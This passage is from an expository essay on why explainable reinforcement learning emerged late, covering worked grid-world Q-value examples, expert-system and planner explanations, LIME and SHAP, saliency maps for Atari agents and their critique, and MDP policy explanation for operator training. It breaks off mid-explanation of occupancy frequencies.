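# Why explainable reinforcement learning began late, and how the aim of helping users interpret learned policies shaped it

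## What is there to explain in a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train players of Go, chess and StarCraft II, and to control robots. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making these agents understandable to people. It became a named field only between about 2017 and 2020, decades after research on explainable artificial intelligence began. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, traces that research back to the early 1970s and to expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules hand-written by specialists.

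Training gives the agent a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Even if the policy is correct, complete and open to inspection, a person who has inspected all of it may still have no idea why the agent acts as it does. A very small example shows this, but it needs a few definitions first.

### States, actions and returns

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as the square a robot stands on. In each state the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a reward, a single number. The standard formal description is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption, which *Deep Reinforcement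 Learning* (2026) lists among the basics, that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state and reward.

A policy, π, assigns an action to each state (or, in some versions, a probability to each action). The agent's objective is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards from now on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, and it makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 0, the agent ignores everything after the next reward.

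The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Once an agent has good Q-values, choosing is trivial. It looks up the values of the available actions and takes the largest, which is the greedy policy:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s,a)

If the Q-values are those of the best possible behaviour, the greedy policy is optimal. The agent does not need to look ahead, because the Q-values already include expected future rewards.

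### A robot, a wet floor and a trap

As an example, suppose a robot is in a building laid out as a three-by-three grid, with a solid pillar in the middle square. It starts in the south-west corner, and its goal is two squares away in the south-east corner. The square between them has a wet floor, and there is a trap just south of that square.

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North row | floor | floor | floor |
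| Centre row | floor | pillar | floor |
| South row | start | wet floor | goal |
| Beyond the south wall | – | trap | – |

The run ends when the robot reaches the goal, which earns 10, or falls into the trap, which earns −10. Every other move earns 0. The robot always goes where it steers, except on the wet floor, where it slides into the trap one time in five whichever way it tries to go. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

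On the wet floor, driving east is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The robot needs one unrewarded move to get there from the start, so going east from the start is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.40. The way round the pillar takes six safe moves, with the reward on the sixth, so going north from the start is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. The robot could also drive into the wall, which wastes a move and leaves it where it was.

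| Action at the start | Calculation | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| North, round the pillar | 0.9⁵ × 10 | 5.90 |
| East, over the wet floor | 0.9 × 6 | 5.40 |
| West or south, into the wall | 0.9 × 5.90 | 5.31 |

The greedy robot goes north, away from a goal two squares off, and somebody watching asks why. The Q-values show that north is the better action, since 5.90 is more than 5.40, but not why it is better. Crossing the wet floor and bumping into a wall even have similar Q-values, though crossing carries a one-in-five chance of disaster and bumping into the wall is merely pointless.

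It gets worse if we change the building. Dry the floor, take away the trap, and let the goal pay 10 to a robot that enters from the north but only 6 to one that enters from the west. All the Q-values at the start stay exactly as they were. In the first building the robot avoids a danger and in the second it goes for a bigger payment, and nobody could tell from the values at the start which of the two they were watching. (The rest of the table would give it away: steering south from the middle square is worth −10 in the first building and 5.40 in the second. With seven squares and four actions there are 28 numbers to search, so the detective work is feasible.)

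The robot's choice also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8 and nothing else changed, the long way is worth 3.28 and the wet floor 4.80, so the robot risks the wet floor. Its choice switches at about γ = 0.88. One correct answer to "why the long way?" is therefore that a designer set γ to 0.9, though few people who ask would be looking for that answer.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, formalised the problem. In their example an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, without discounting, and the best continuation on either gives a reward of 2. Both first actions then have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from the value of the first state which path the agent expects to follow. They conclude that no method can reliably recover an agent's expected future from its Q-values alone after training, and that the information has to be collected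 while the agent learns. They acknowledge that a person who can also simulate the environment can run the policy forward and watch where it goes, but they object that this shows how the agent behaves when tested, which may differ from what it came to expect in training.

The numbers also have no names attached. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) describe a grid in which an agent must reach a goal past traps and a monster that carry the same large penalty. As they point out, the agent works with numerical rewards and coordinates and has no concept of an enemy, so a low value beside the monster looks just like a low value beside a trap.

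### One action, one stretch of behaviour, or the whole policy

Different people want different things explained. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of behaviour, or the policy.

A person might ask about a single action, such as why the robot in the building goes north from the start. Usually they have an alternative in mind and mean "why north and not east?" A contrastive explanation answers that question. In this case, the explanation could be that east is quicker but carries a one-in-five risk of ending up in the trap.

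A question about a stretch of behaviour compares sequences of actions. Van der Waa and colleagues imagine a user who asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up. Answering requires working out where the user's route would have led, which takes more than looking up one rejected action in the table.

A user may also ask about the policy as a whole, such as whether the robot will ever cross the wet floor. It never does when it begins from the start. But if somebody sets it down on the wet square, it heads straight for the goal, because going east from there is worth 6 and going back west only 2.25. A person could watch a thousand runs from the start without learning this, though it is probably what a safety inspector would most want to know.

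The usual vocabulary has only two terms for these three targets. Puiutta and Veith's early survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adopted the distinction between local explanations, which account for one decision, and global ones, which describe the model's behaviour in general. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, still uses this distinction. Neither term fits a stretch of behaviour well. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Milani, Topin and colleagues, instead groups explanations by whether they point to features of the current state, point to training experience or parts of the MDP, or explain long-term behaviour. Saulières finds no consensus among the surveys on how to classify the work.

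### Readable policies and explanations added afterwards

Researchers can explain a policy in two ways. They can restrict the agent from the outset to a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, so that the policy is its own explanation. The literature calls this built-in explanation intrinsic. Or they can let the agent learn in whatever form works best and produce a post hoc explanation after training. Puiutta and Veith write that post hoc methods usually leave the original model's accuracy intact, but that it is harder to get simple and satisfying explanations out of them.

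One common post hoc method is to train a second, readable policy, called a surrogate policy, to imitate the opaque one. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. However, 20 of those 54 concern policies split into sub-tasks, and only 12 of the 20 focused on interpretability.

A surrogate is useful only so far as it matches the original, a property called fidelity. Bekkemoen describes the usual measure as the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the original. (Some authors call this "faithfulness", and Bekkemoen finds no clear distinction between the two terms.) In the building, "go clockwise round the pillar" is a short surrogate that agrees with the robot's policy on six of the seven squares, a fidelity of 86%. On the squares that the robot visits from the start, its fidelity is 100%. The one disagreement is on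 the wet floor, where clockwise means west and the robot goes east. Fidelity therefore depends on which states are counted, and a surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong in the only dangerous state. Milani and colleagues raise a related concern about imitation in general, that a surrogate based on the states in the original's demonstrations may fail in new ones.

Even a perfectly faithful description of a policy can let a person predict what an agent will do without explaining why. The rule "Go clockwise, but from the wet floor go east" reproduces the policy exactly and predicts every move, but it leaves out the trap, so a person who reads it doesn't learn the reason for those moves.

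Many authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Bekkemoen treats interpretability as passive (the system can be understood) and explainability as active (the system explains itself), but then uses "explainability" for both. Saulières also puts both under XRL and acknowledges that this usage is loose. From here on, an interpretable or readable policy is one that a person can follow by reading it, an explanation is anything that accounts for an agent's behaviour to a person, and XRL covers both. The choice of definition affects which papers count as early work. Milani and colleagues include only papers that have explainability or interpretability as a stated goal, and Bekkemoen leaves out studies where it is a by-product, whereas Saulières also includes some that aimed for better performance.

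### Computed policies and learned policies

The calculations for the wet floor relied on a known probability of one in five. The transition probabilities and the rewards make up the model of the environment, and anyone who has the model can work out every Q-value before the robot moves. Dynamic programming does this by starting with a guess for each square, then repeatedly replacing each guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next square, until the numbers stop changing. This is called planning, although Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the word can also mean finding a sequence of actions rather than a policy.

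A learner does without the model. Milani and colleagues make this part of their definition of RL: the transition and reward functions are unknown. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent acts, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and shifts its estimate by a fraction η towards what it has just observed:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Suppose the robot's estimate for driving east on the wet floor is 6, and η is 0.1. It slides into the trap, and the estimate falls to 6 + 0.1 × (−10 − 6) = 4.4. On the next attempt it reaches the goal, and the estimate rises to 4.4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4.4) = 4.96. If the robot keeps trying every action in every square, and η shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimate settles at 6, the planner's figure. Yet the robot records a slide into the trap only by lowering this estimate, and never stores the one-in-five chance of sliding or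 the fact that there is a trap.

The planner and the learner can thus end up with the same Q-values and the same policy, but the planner's user can also find the wet floor in the model. The learner's user has only the numbers and whatever somebody recorded during training. Those numbers may also be wrong. About one learner in nine would make its first ten crossings without a slide and overrate the short way for a while. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed store of past experience, and it overestimated how often it would go bust, so it stopped drawing cards early. Explaining that caution from the rules of blackjack would be wrong, because it came from the agent's overestimate.

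The border is slightly blurred. Some agents learn a model as they go, and van der Waa and colleagues suggest training one separately if necessary, so that it can be used to answer questions. At the other extreme, deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of Q-values, or the policy itself, with a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable weights. Backgammon, for example, has around 10²⁰ positions, too many for any table. With a network, the user no longer has even a table like the one with 28 numbers to look at.

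The age of the field depends on whether it includes explanations of any MDP policy or only of policies learned by trial and error. Under the broader definition, it dates back to 2009 at the latest. That year, in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black automatically generated explanations for policies that advise undergraduates on courses and help people with dementia wash their hands. They tested the course-advice explanations on students. They presented the work at a planning conference, and their method started from an MDP written by a designer. Few studies explained policies learned by trial and error before 2017, which is partly why Bekkemoen limited the search to studies from 2017 onward.

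## Why are plans and classifiers easier to explain than learned policies?

In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) attribute the shortage of work on explaining RL to technical causes: rewards arrive late, credit for them is hard to assign, and the data break an assumption that most machine learning relies on. These difficulties are real, but judging how much they matter requires comparing learned policies with other systems. Expert systems, planners and classifiers (programs that assign a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph) each gave researchers something to build an explanation from. A policy learned by trial and error lacks much of this material, though researchers can reconstruct some of it.

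### Rules that left a trail

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on treating infections, could explain why it was asking a question. In a sample consultation from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, one question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and shows the rule it is trying to apply. According to this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW shows where a fact came from, which may be a rule or the physician's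 answer to an earlier question.

MYCIN needed little machinery to explain its reasoning. During a consultation it built a tree of goals, and stored with each goal the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down. The rules were made from only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a rule by filling in the blanks. The explanation could hardly misrepresent the reasoning, because it was a printout of the goals and rules MYCIN had actually used.

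MYCIN's rules still left a lot unexplained, as Clancey discovered when he tried to teach medical students from them. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that this reason appears nowhere in the program. And if a student asked why MYCIN tested one hypothesis before another, the reason was often that somebody had typed the rules in that order. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't.

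In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. Its explanations were translations of its code, so a physician who asked about calcium would learn that the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and recorded their questions. Translated code can answer those who asked how the program calculated a figure, but not those who asked why the calculation was sensible.

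Swartout compares such a program to somebody who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The designer used medical reasons to write the program but left them out because it runs without them. In XPLAIN, another program wrote the advisor and recorded its reasoning. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke this into steps, using medical facts and general principles. One fact was that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. One principle was to give less of a drug to a patient with a condition that worsens its harmful effects. Together these produced the step "if potassium is low, reduce the dose", and a physician who asked why the advisor needed a potassium reading got the medical reason.

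Like the tetracycline rule, a learned policy doesn't include the reasons behind it, but no author ever worked out reasons that could be added later. The closest equivalent to XPLAIN's recorded reasoning is the experience that shaped the policy, which is why Yau and colleagues argued for recording an agent's expectations during training.

### What each step of a plan is for

A planner has to work out what an action is good for before it can choose it. In classical planning, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The planner's model lists the conditions that each action needs and the conditions that it brings about. Suppose a robot has to get into a locked room:

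| Step | Needs | Supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | – | the robot has the key |
| Unlock the door | the robot has the key | the door is unlocked |
| Enter the room | the door is unlocked | the robot is in the room (the goal) |

A causal link records that one action supplies a condition that a later action needs. A program can answer "why fetch the key?" just by following the links: unlocking the door requires the key, entering requires an unlocked door, and entering achieves the goal. The program can also identify unnecessary steps. If someone adds a step in which the robot polishes the door handle, no link connects that step to the goal. If the door is already unlocked, the links show that the robot no longer needs to fetch the key or unlock the door.

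Planning researchers originally kept such records so that programs could reuse old plans. In *A Theory of Plan Modification* (1990), Kambhampati stores each plan with a "validation structure", a layered explanation of why the plan is correct given what the planner knows. The planner produces this explanation while planning. Adapting the plan to a new situation means removing the inconsistencies that the situation creates in the explanation. Kambhampati and Hendler set out the theory at length in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (1992).

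The same sort of record can also be used to explain plans to people. *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that helps people assemble a home theatre, explains the plan, and repairs it when something goes wrong. *User-Centered Planning* notes that plans of this type contain explicit causal links, which the system can use in its explanations. An evaluation found that the assistant helped, particularly people who knew little about the subject, but it tested the whole assistant and not the explanations alone.

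With enough practice, a Q-learner given the locked room, a reward of 10 for entering and γ = 0.9 takes the same three actions in the same order. Their Q-values are 8.1, 9 and 10. As with the wet floor, an observer can't tell from these values why the learner takes each action, or that the key opens the lock. A model-free learner doesn't store what an action needs or supplies, so it can't report how the actions are linked.

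However, somebody else can often recover them. Anybody with a simulator can remove the key and see whether the door still opens. Even a log of past behaviour may be enough. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) used about 600,000 recorded interactions of a simulated two-legged walker, merging similar states into a graph of about 150,000 nodes. Around 900 of these were "risky", meaning that the walker had fallen or that every recorded path onward led to a fall. To explain the danger at a given moment, the method collects the nodes within a few steps of the current one, fits a linear model that separates the risky nodes from the safe ones, and reports the features with the largest weights. In one example, these were the angle and speed of the joint between the front leg and the body.

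So a missing model doesn't rule out explanation. But the same graph applies to any agent in that environment, so it explains what is dangerous for a walker, not what this particular walker has learned about danger. A planner's links don't have this problem, because the planner used them to choose its actions.

Individual steps are easier to justify in a plan than in a learned policy, but a whole plan can still be hard to explain. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps is hard to communicate, and that solutions computed for MDPs are at least as complex as those in traditional RL.

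### One input and one output

Classifiers have no causal links either. They usually come from supervised learning, which trains a program on examples paired with the right answers, such as past loan applications and whether the applicants repaid. A modern classifier may be a neural network as opaque as any policy, but it makes each decision independently of the others, and researchers have used this to explain its decisions without examining its internal workings.

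LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum of a few features, to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The feature weights serve as the explanation. Davoodi and Komeili justify this approach on the grounds that a model may be very complex overall but still simple around one decision.

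SHAP, published a year later, uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide the credit for an output among the features. Suppose a classifier gives a typical applicant a 40% chance of approval and gives an applicant with a high income and large savings 80%. With only the high income, the chance would be 60%, and with only the savings, 50%. If we add income first, it contributes 20 points and savings contribute another 20. If we add savings first, they contribute 10 points and income contributes 30. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets 25 points and savings get 15, which add up to the 40-point difference between this applicant and the typical one.

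Both tools treat the classifier as a function that anyone can rerun on a changed input. The training set also helps because it shows what normal inputs look like, and therefore what should count as "typical" in the SHAP calculation.

Milani and colleagues observe that a trained policy can be treated like a classifier, with the state as the input and the action as the label. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) cites work that has applied both LIME and SHAP to agents.

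In the locked-room task, we could describe the state by two features: whether the robot has the key and whether the door is locked. We could then use SHAP to explain why the robot fetches the key, taking as the baseline a robot that has the key and faces an unlocked door. Starting from this baseline, changing either feature alone doesn't make the robot fetch the key, but changing both does, so each feature gets half the credit. The resulting explanation, "it has no key, and the door is locked", is correct, and most people would be content with it, but only because they already know what keys are for. If the features were called x₁ and x₂, the calculation would be just as correct, but readers could no longer infer the robot's purpose from it.

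### Which differences actually block an explanation?

The obstacles that Krajna and colleagues name are mostly problems for learning. With delayed reward, a reward may come long after the actions that led to it, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those actions deserve credit. Fetching the key, for example, brings no reward by itself, and its whole value of 8.1 comes from a reward two steps later. The learner has already solved this problem during training, well or badly, when someone asks for an explanation. The Q-value includes the credit but doesn't show the later steps and rewards that produced it. A tool like LIME can therefore still find what triggered an action, but its explanation is incomplete because it leaves out what the action was for.

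Their remaining obstacle is that most machine learning assumes examples are independent and identically distributed, like cards drawn from a pack that is reshuffled each time. An agent's experiences aren't, because each action affects the next situation and all the rewards after it. This is less of a problem for LIME and SHAP, which examine a finished policy one state at a time, but it matters when they make up new states. The SHAP calculation for the key used a robot with no key in front of an unlocked door. If only this robot can unlock the door, and it never puts the key down, it has never been in that state. SHAP can still produce an explanation, but the explanation is unreliable because training never corrected what the policy does there.

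Gajcin and Dusparic list four differences between supervised learning and RL, two of which are about time. An agent's states depend on one another, and the causes of a decision may lie in the past or the future. In their example, an agent must pick up a coloured key and take it to the lock of the same colour. It might move right because it picked up the blue key earlier, or because the blue lock is farther to the right.

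How serious this is depends on what the state contains. If the state includes the blue key in the agent's possession, the policy responds only to the current state and needs no history. A user may want to know how the agent got the key, but that isn't a missing cause. If the agent has a memory of earlier observations, an explanation from the current observation alone leaves out part of the cause. An explanation that uses only the current state always leaves out the future, which somebody has to supply from a model, a simulator or records.

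They also argue that an agent's decision can depend on things that aren't features of the state, such as its goals or priorities. In their grid, each patch of ice carries a small chance of a large penalty. An agent may cross the ice because it puts speed before safety, and a tool that only highlights squares can't reveal that. This comes closest to a real obstacle to explaining policies, but only for that kind of tool. The priorities come from the rewards and the discount factor, which a developer can inspect even if a layperson can't.

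Finally, RL has no natural equivalent of a training set, which LIME and some similar methods rely on. A log of visited states can serve as a substitute, as it did for Davoodi and Komeili, but researchers must still choose which part of the log to use, because early in training an agent visits many states that it later learns to avoid.

The differences make explanations of learned policies incomplete and sometimes unreliable, but not impossible. In 2014, Simonyan and colleagues published a method for mapping which pixels matter to an image classifier, and by 2016 at least two groups had used maps of this type on deep RL agents. The tools themselves were new, so if the technical differences delayed their use on RL agents, they did so for only about two years, a small part of a delay of decades.

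### Saliency maps for Atari players

These heat maps, called saliency maps, colour the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. They are a good test of how well a borrowed tool works. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain agents that play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They write that they could not use earlier explanations of MDP policies because those methods assumed an exact model and state features that people could read. The existing saliency maps for agents used gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and were hard to interpret.

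They blurred small patches of the screen instead. Each agent's network had two outputs: a score for every available action (the "actor") and an estimate of the future reward (the "critic"). For each frame, the method works as follows:

1. Pick a location (i, j) and make a blurred copy A of the frame I.
2. Blend the two with a mask M that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out around it, which gives a frame that is blurred only near that point: I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
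3. Run the network on the altered frame, leave the earlier frames as they were, and measure how far the action scores u move: S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖².
4. Repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction and lay the results over the picture, in blue for the actor. The same procedure with the critic's estimate gives a second map in red.

Suppose the scores for up, down and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.6 and 0.5. The saliency of that spot is ½(1.0² + 0.6²) = 0.68. If blurring an empty corner changes only the first score, to 1.9, the saliency there is 0.005. The method uses blurring because covering a patch with a grey square introduces new edges and colours, to which the network may react, while blurring the ball only makes its position less certain. Squaring the differences removes their signs, so the map shows that the ball matters but not which action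 it favours.

The researchers changed their minds about some agents after seeing the maps. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The map showed that while setting up the shot, the agent paid attention to little except its own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked because the opponent was entirely predictable. The maps also showed that a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent was ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that there was no penalty for being caught by one.

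The researchers tested whether the saliency maps could reveal a feature they knew to be important. At the top of each frame, they added "hint" pixels that encoded a strong agent's most likely move, then trained new agents to predict that agent's moves. Control agents got random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried. This is the cleanest result in the paper, but it concerns supervised learning, because these agents learned from labelled moves and not from rewards.

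They then tried the maps on laypeople. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout players, one that relied on the hints and one control, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair they asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Converted from percentages, the answers were:

| | Can't tell | Agent relying on hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 5 | 15 | 11 |
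| Video with saliency map | 5 | 8 | 18 |

The share of right answers rose from 35% to 58%. The study was small and used only one game, and everyone saw the maps on the second viewing, so some of the improvement could have come from watching twice. Still, 21 of the 31 students identified the hint pixels as what the first agent mainly used, which they were unlikely to have guessed without the map. The task suited the maps because the agent's flaw was relying on something visible on the screen, and the students only had to notice that the map highlighted it.

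### Testing what people read off the maps

Researchers were drawing much bolder conclusions than that from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers contained 46 claims, all based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the highlighted areas, and 40 also included an inference about what it had learned. Only three of the claims were supported by any further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

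Atrey and colleagues proposed treating such claims as hypotheses and testing them by changing the game. Blurring produces pictures that the game could never show, so they used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object and let the game draw the resulting screen. If an agent has learned to recognise an object, the saliency should follow that object when it moves. They tested three claims this way, with three types of saliency map.

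The best-known claim was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents tend to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, tunnel included, and found that the tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its position. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency.

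In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the agent's saliency map highlighted the score display, often as strongly as the player's own figure. This could mean that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The experimenters froze the score, randomised it, reset it now and then, or made it count down. All of these changes hurt the agent's performance, to different degrees, so the score did matter. But the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way each time. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was never above 0.28, so someone with only the maps could not have distinguished a mild disruption from a severe one.

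The experimenters had formed the final claim themselves from watching the maps, where enemies seemed to light up as they came close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak for all five enemies, −0.30 at the strongest. When the experimenters moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlation practically vanished. They had seen a pattern that wasn't there, and simple counting would have been enough to show this.

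"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are tools for exploration rather than explanation, because a map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent but can't confirm it. The evidence comes from one training method and two games, so it can't show how often such interpretations fail. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, and most of the claims in the paper's survey had not been tested.

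The Breakout map may have been correct despite the result. Perhaps the agent had never learned what a tunnel is, and had only learned to respond to a gap in certain places. In that case, the map correctly showed the network reacting differently to different gaps, and the mistake was in people's written explanation of it. This would also explain why the maps did so well with the hint pixels, where the question was whether a part of the screen affected the output. Blurring measures that effect, but it doesn't measure anything that could show what the agent is trying to do.

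Later surveys differ on this criticism. Milani and colleagues accept that conclusions drawn from saliency maps are highly subjective, and want more reliable explanations for real-world use. Gajcin and Dusparic still find the maps useful for showing which areas matter, and object mainly that they ignore the agent's plans and goals. But they also write that the Breakout agent attends to the top of the wall because its future rewards lie there, which is the kind of interpretation that Atrey and colleagues wanted people to test first.

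Other researchers worked on improving the maps. A method called SARFA, which Gajcin and Dusparic describe, explains a chess program's move by removing pieces from the board one at a time. It counts a piece as important only if removing it affects that move in particular and not the other moves as well. This addresses the loss of information caused by squaring the differences. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later compared blurring and similar methods. Greydanus and colleagues had never expected the maps to be enough by themselves, and wrote that explanations that satisfy people would take "not one, but many techniques".

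## Who explained policies before 2016?

Several groups explained policies to users well before the first saliency maps of Atari agents. They worked with planners, so they could use a model of the environment in their explanations. In the same years, researchers whose agents learned by trial and error produced some policies that people could read, though most of them wanted rules or trees for reasons other than readability.

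### Training power-plant operators

Emergencies in power plants are rare, so novices get little practice at handling them and experienced operators can forget how. By 2005, a group in Mexico had built a prototype assistant that trains operators on a simulator, and over the next few years they worked on making it explain its advice. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, describe an exercise in which the water level in a tank called the steam drum becomes unstable, and the trainee has to adjust valves to return the drum to a safe state. Four variables describe the situation: drum pressure, steam flow, feed-water flow and the power the plant is generating. The assistant gets the right sequence of actions from the optimal policy of an MDP. When the trainee does something else, or does the right thing at the wrong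 time, the assistant explains what to do and why.

At first an expert wrote all the explanations. Each gave the trainee a recommended action, a reason in words, and a diagram of the plant with one variable highlighted. In one example, the trainee should close the feed-water valve because the plant is generating no power, and the diagram highlights power generation.

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, tested these explanations on ten potential users with different amounts of experience. The assistant pointed out errors and suggested actions to everybody, but gave explanations to only one of two groups. Afterwards, both groups faced similar emergencies without the assistant. The group that had seen explanations needed significantly fewer attempts to reach the goal without errors. The sample was very small, but the experiment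 measured whether people could do the job once the explanations were gone, which is the purpose of training.

Writing explanations by hand was slow, so the group wanted to generate them. They noticed that the expert always started with the variable that mattered most in the situation, and looked for a way to find this "relevant variable" automatically. They came up with two rules that each take the current state s, change one variable X, and keep the others fixed.

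- The utility rule measures how much the value of the state can change: relevance(X) = max V(s′) − min V(s′), where s′ ranges over the states that differ from s at most in X, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under the optimal policy.
- The policy rule counts the states s′ in which the optimal action is different from the one in s.

The locked room from the previous section is small enough to try this on. The robot gets 10 for entering, and γ is 0.9.

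| Has the key? | Door | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | locked | fetch the key | 8.1 |
| yes | locked | unlock the door | 9 |
| no | unlocked | enter | 10 |
| yes | unlocked | enter | 10 |

The robot starts in the top row. Giving it the key changes the value by 0.9, and unlocking the door changes it by 1.9, so the door is the relevant variable. The robot fetches the key because the door is locked. The policy rule gives a tie, since either change leads to a different action. SHAP split the credit equally and relied on the third row, which a learner may never have visited. A planner computes a value for every state, including those that never occur, so the comparison is sound for a planner.

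In ten test cases, Elizalde and colleagues applied the utility rule first and used the policy rule to break ties. They chose the same variable as the expert every time, whereas guessing among the four variables would match about a quarter of the time. On a sample of 30 states, they reported generally strong agreement and found that the utility rule gave the more specific answers.

The relevant variable does not explain the recommendation by itself, though. To put the reason into words, the assistant looked up the recommended action, the relevant variable and their component in a knowledge base about the plant, then filled in a template. Novices also got general facts about valves, which advanced operators did not need. This saves a lot of work, because an expert describes each component once instead of explaining every situation. But somebody still had to write the knowledge base, just as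 Swartout had to add medical knowledge to the digitalis program, because the MDP contains none of this information. The ten users had seen only the expert's explanations, and the group planned to test the generated ones with trainees.

AsistO, another assistant for power-plant operators, came closer to learning. Reyes, Spaan and Sucar, who built it, approximated its MDP from data they collected by exploring a simulator at random. A planner still computed the policy from this learned model, and the model remained available to anyone who wanted to explain the policy.

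### Counting where a policy leads

Changing one variable of the current state shows what triggers an action, but not what happens afterwards. Khan and colleagues wanted to explain an action by its long-term effects, without extra work by an expert. Their main example was an MDP that recommends courses to computer science students at the University of Waterloo. The students choose two of seven electives in each of their last three terms, and they have to pass six in total and cover three subject areas. The MDP has 117.4 million states, and its probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates.

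Khan, Poupart and Black first tried explaining actions with sentences about good outcomes. *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* has four templates, one of which describes an action as the only one with more than a 50% chance of leading to a "preferred scenario", such as covering all three areas. But the best action may not make any single good outcome likely, and then no template fits. An inferior action may also be the best way to reach one particular outcome, so a student could get a true and favourable sentence about a bad choice.

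The 2009 version solves this with occupancy frequencies. The occupancy frequency λ(s′) is the expected number of times that the agent will be in state s′ if it starts in s₀ and follows its policy, with later visits discounted:

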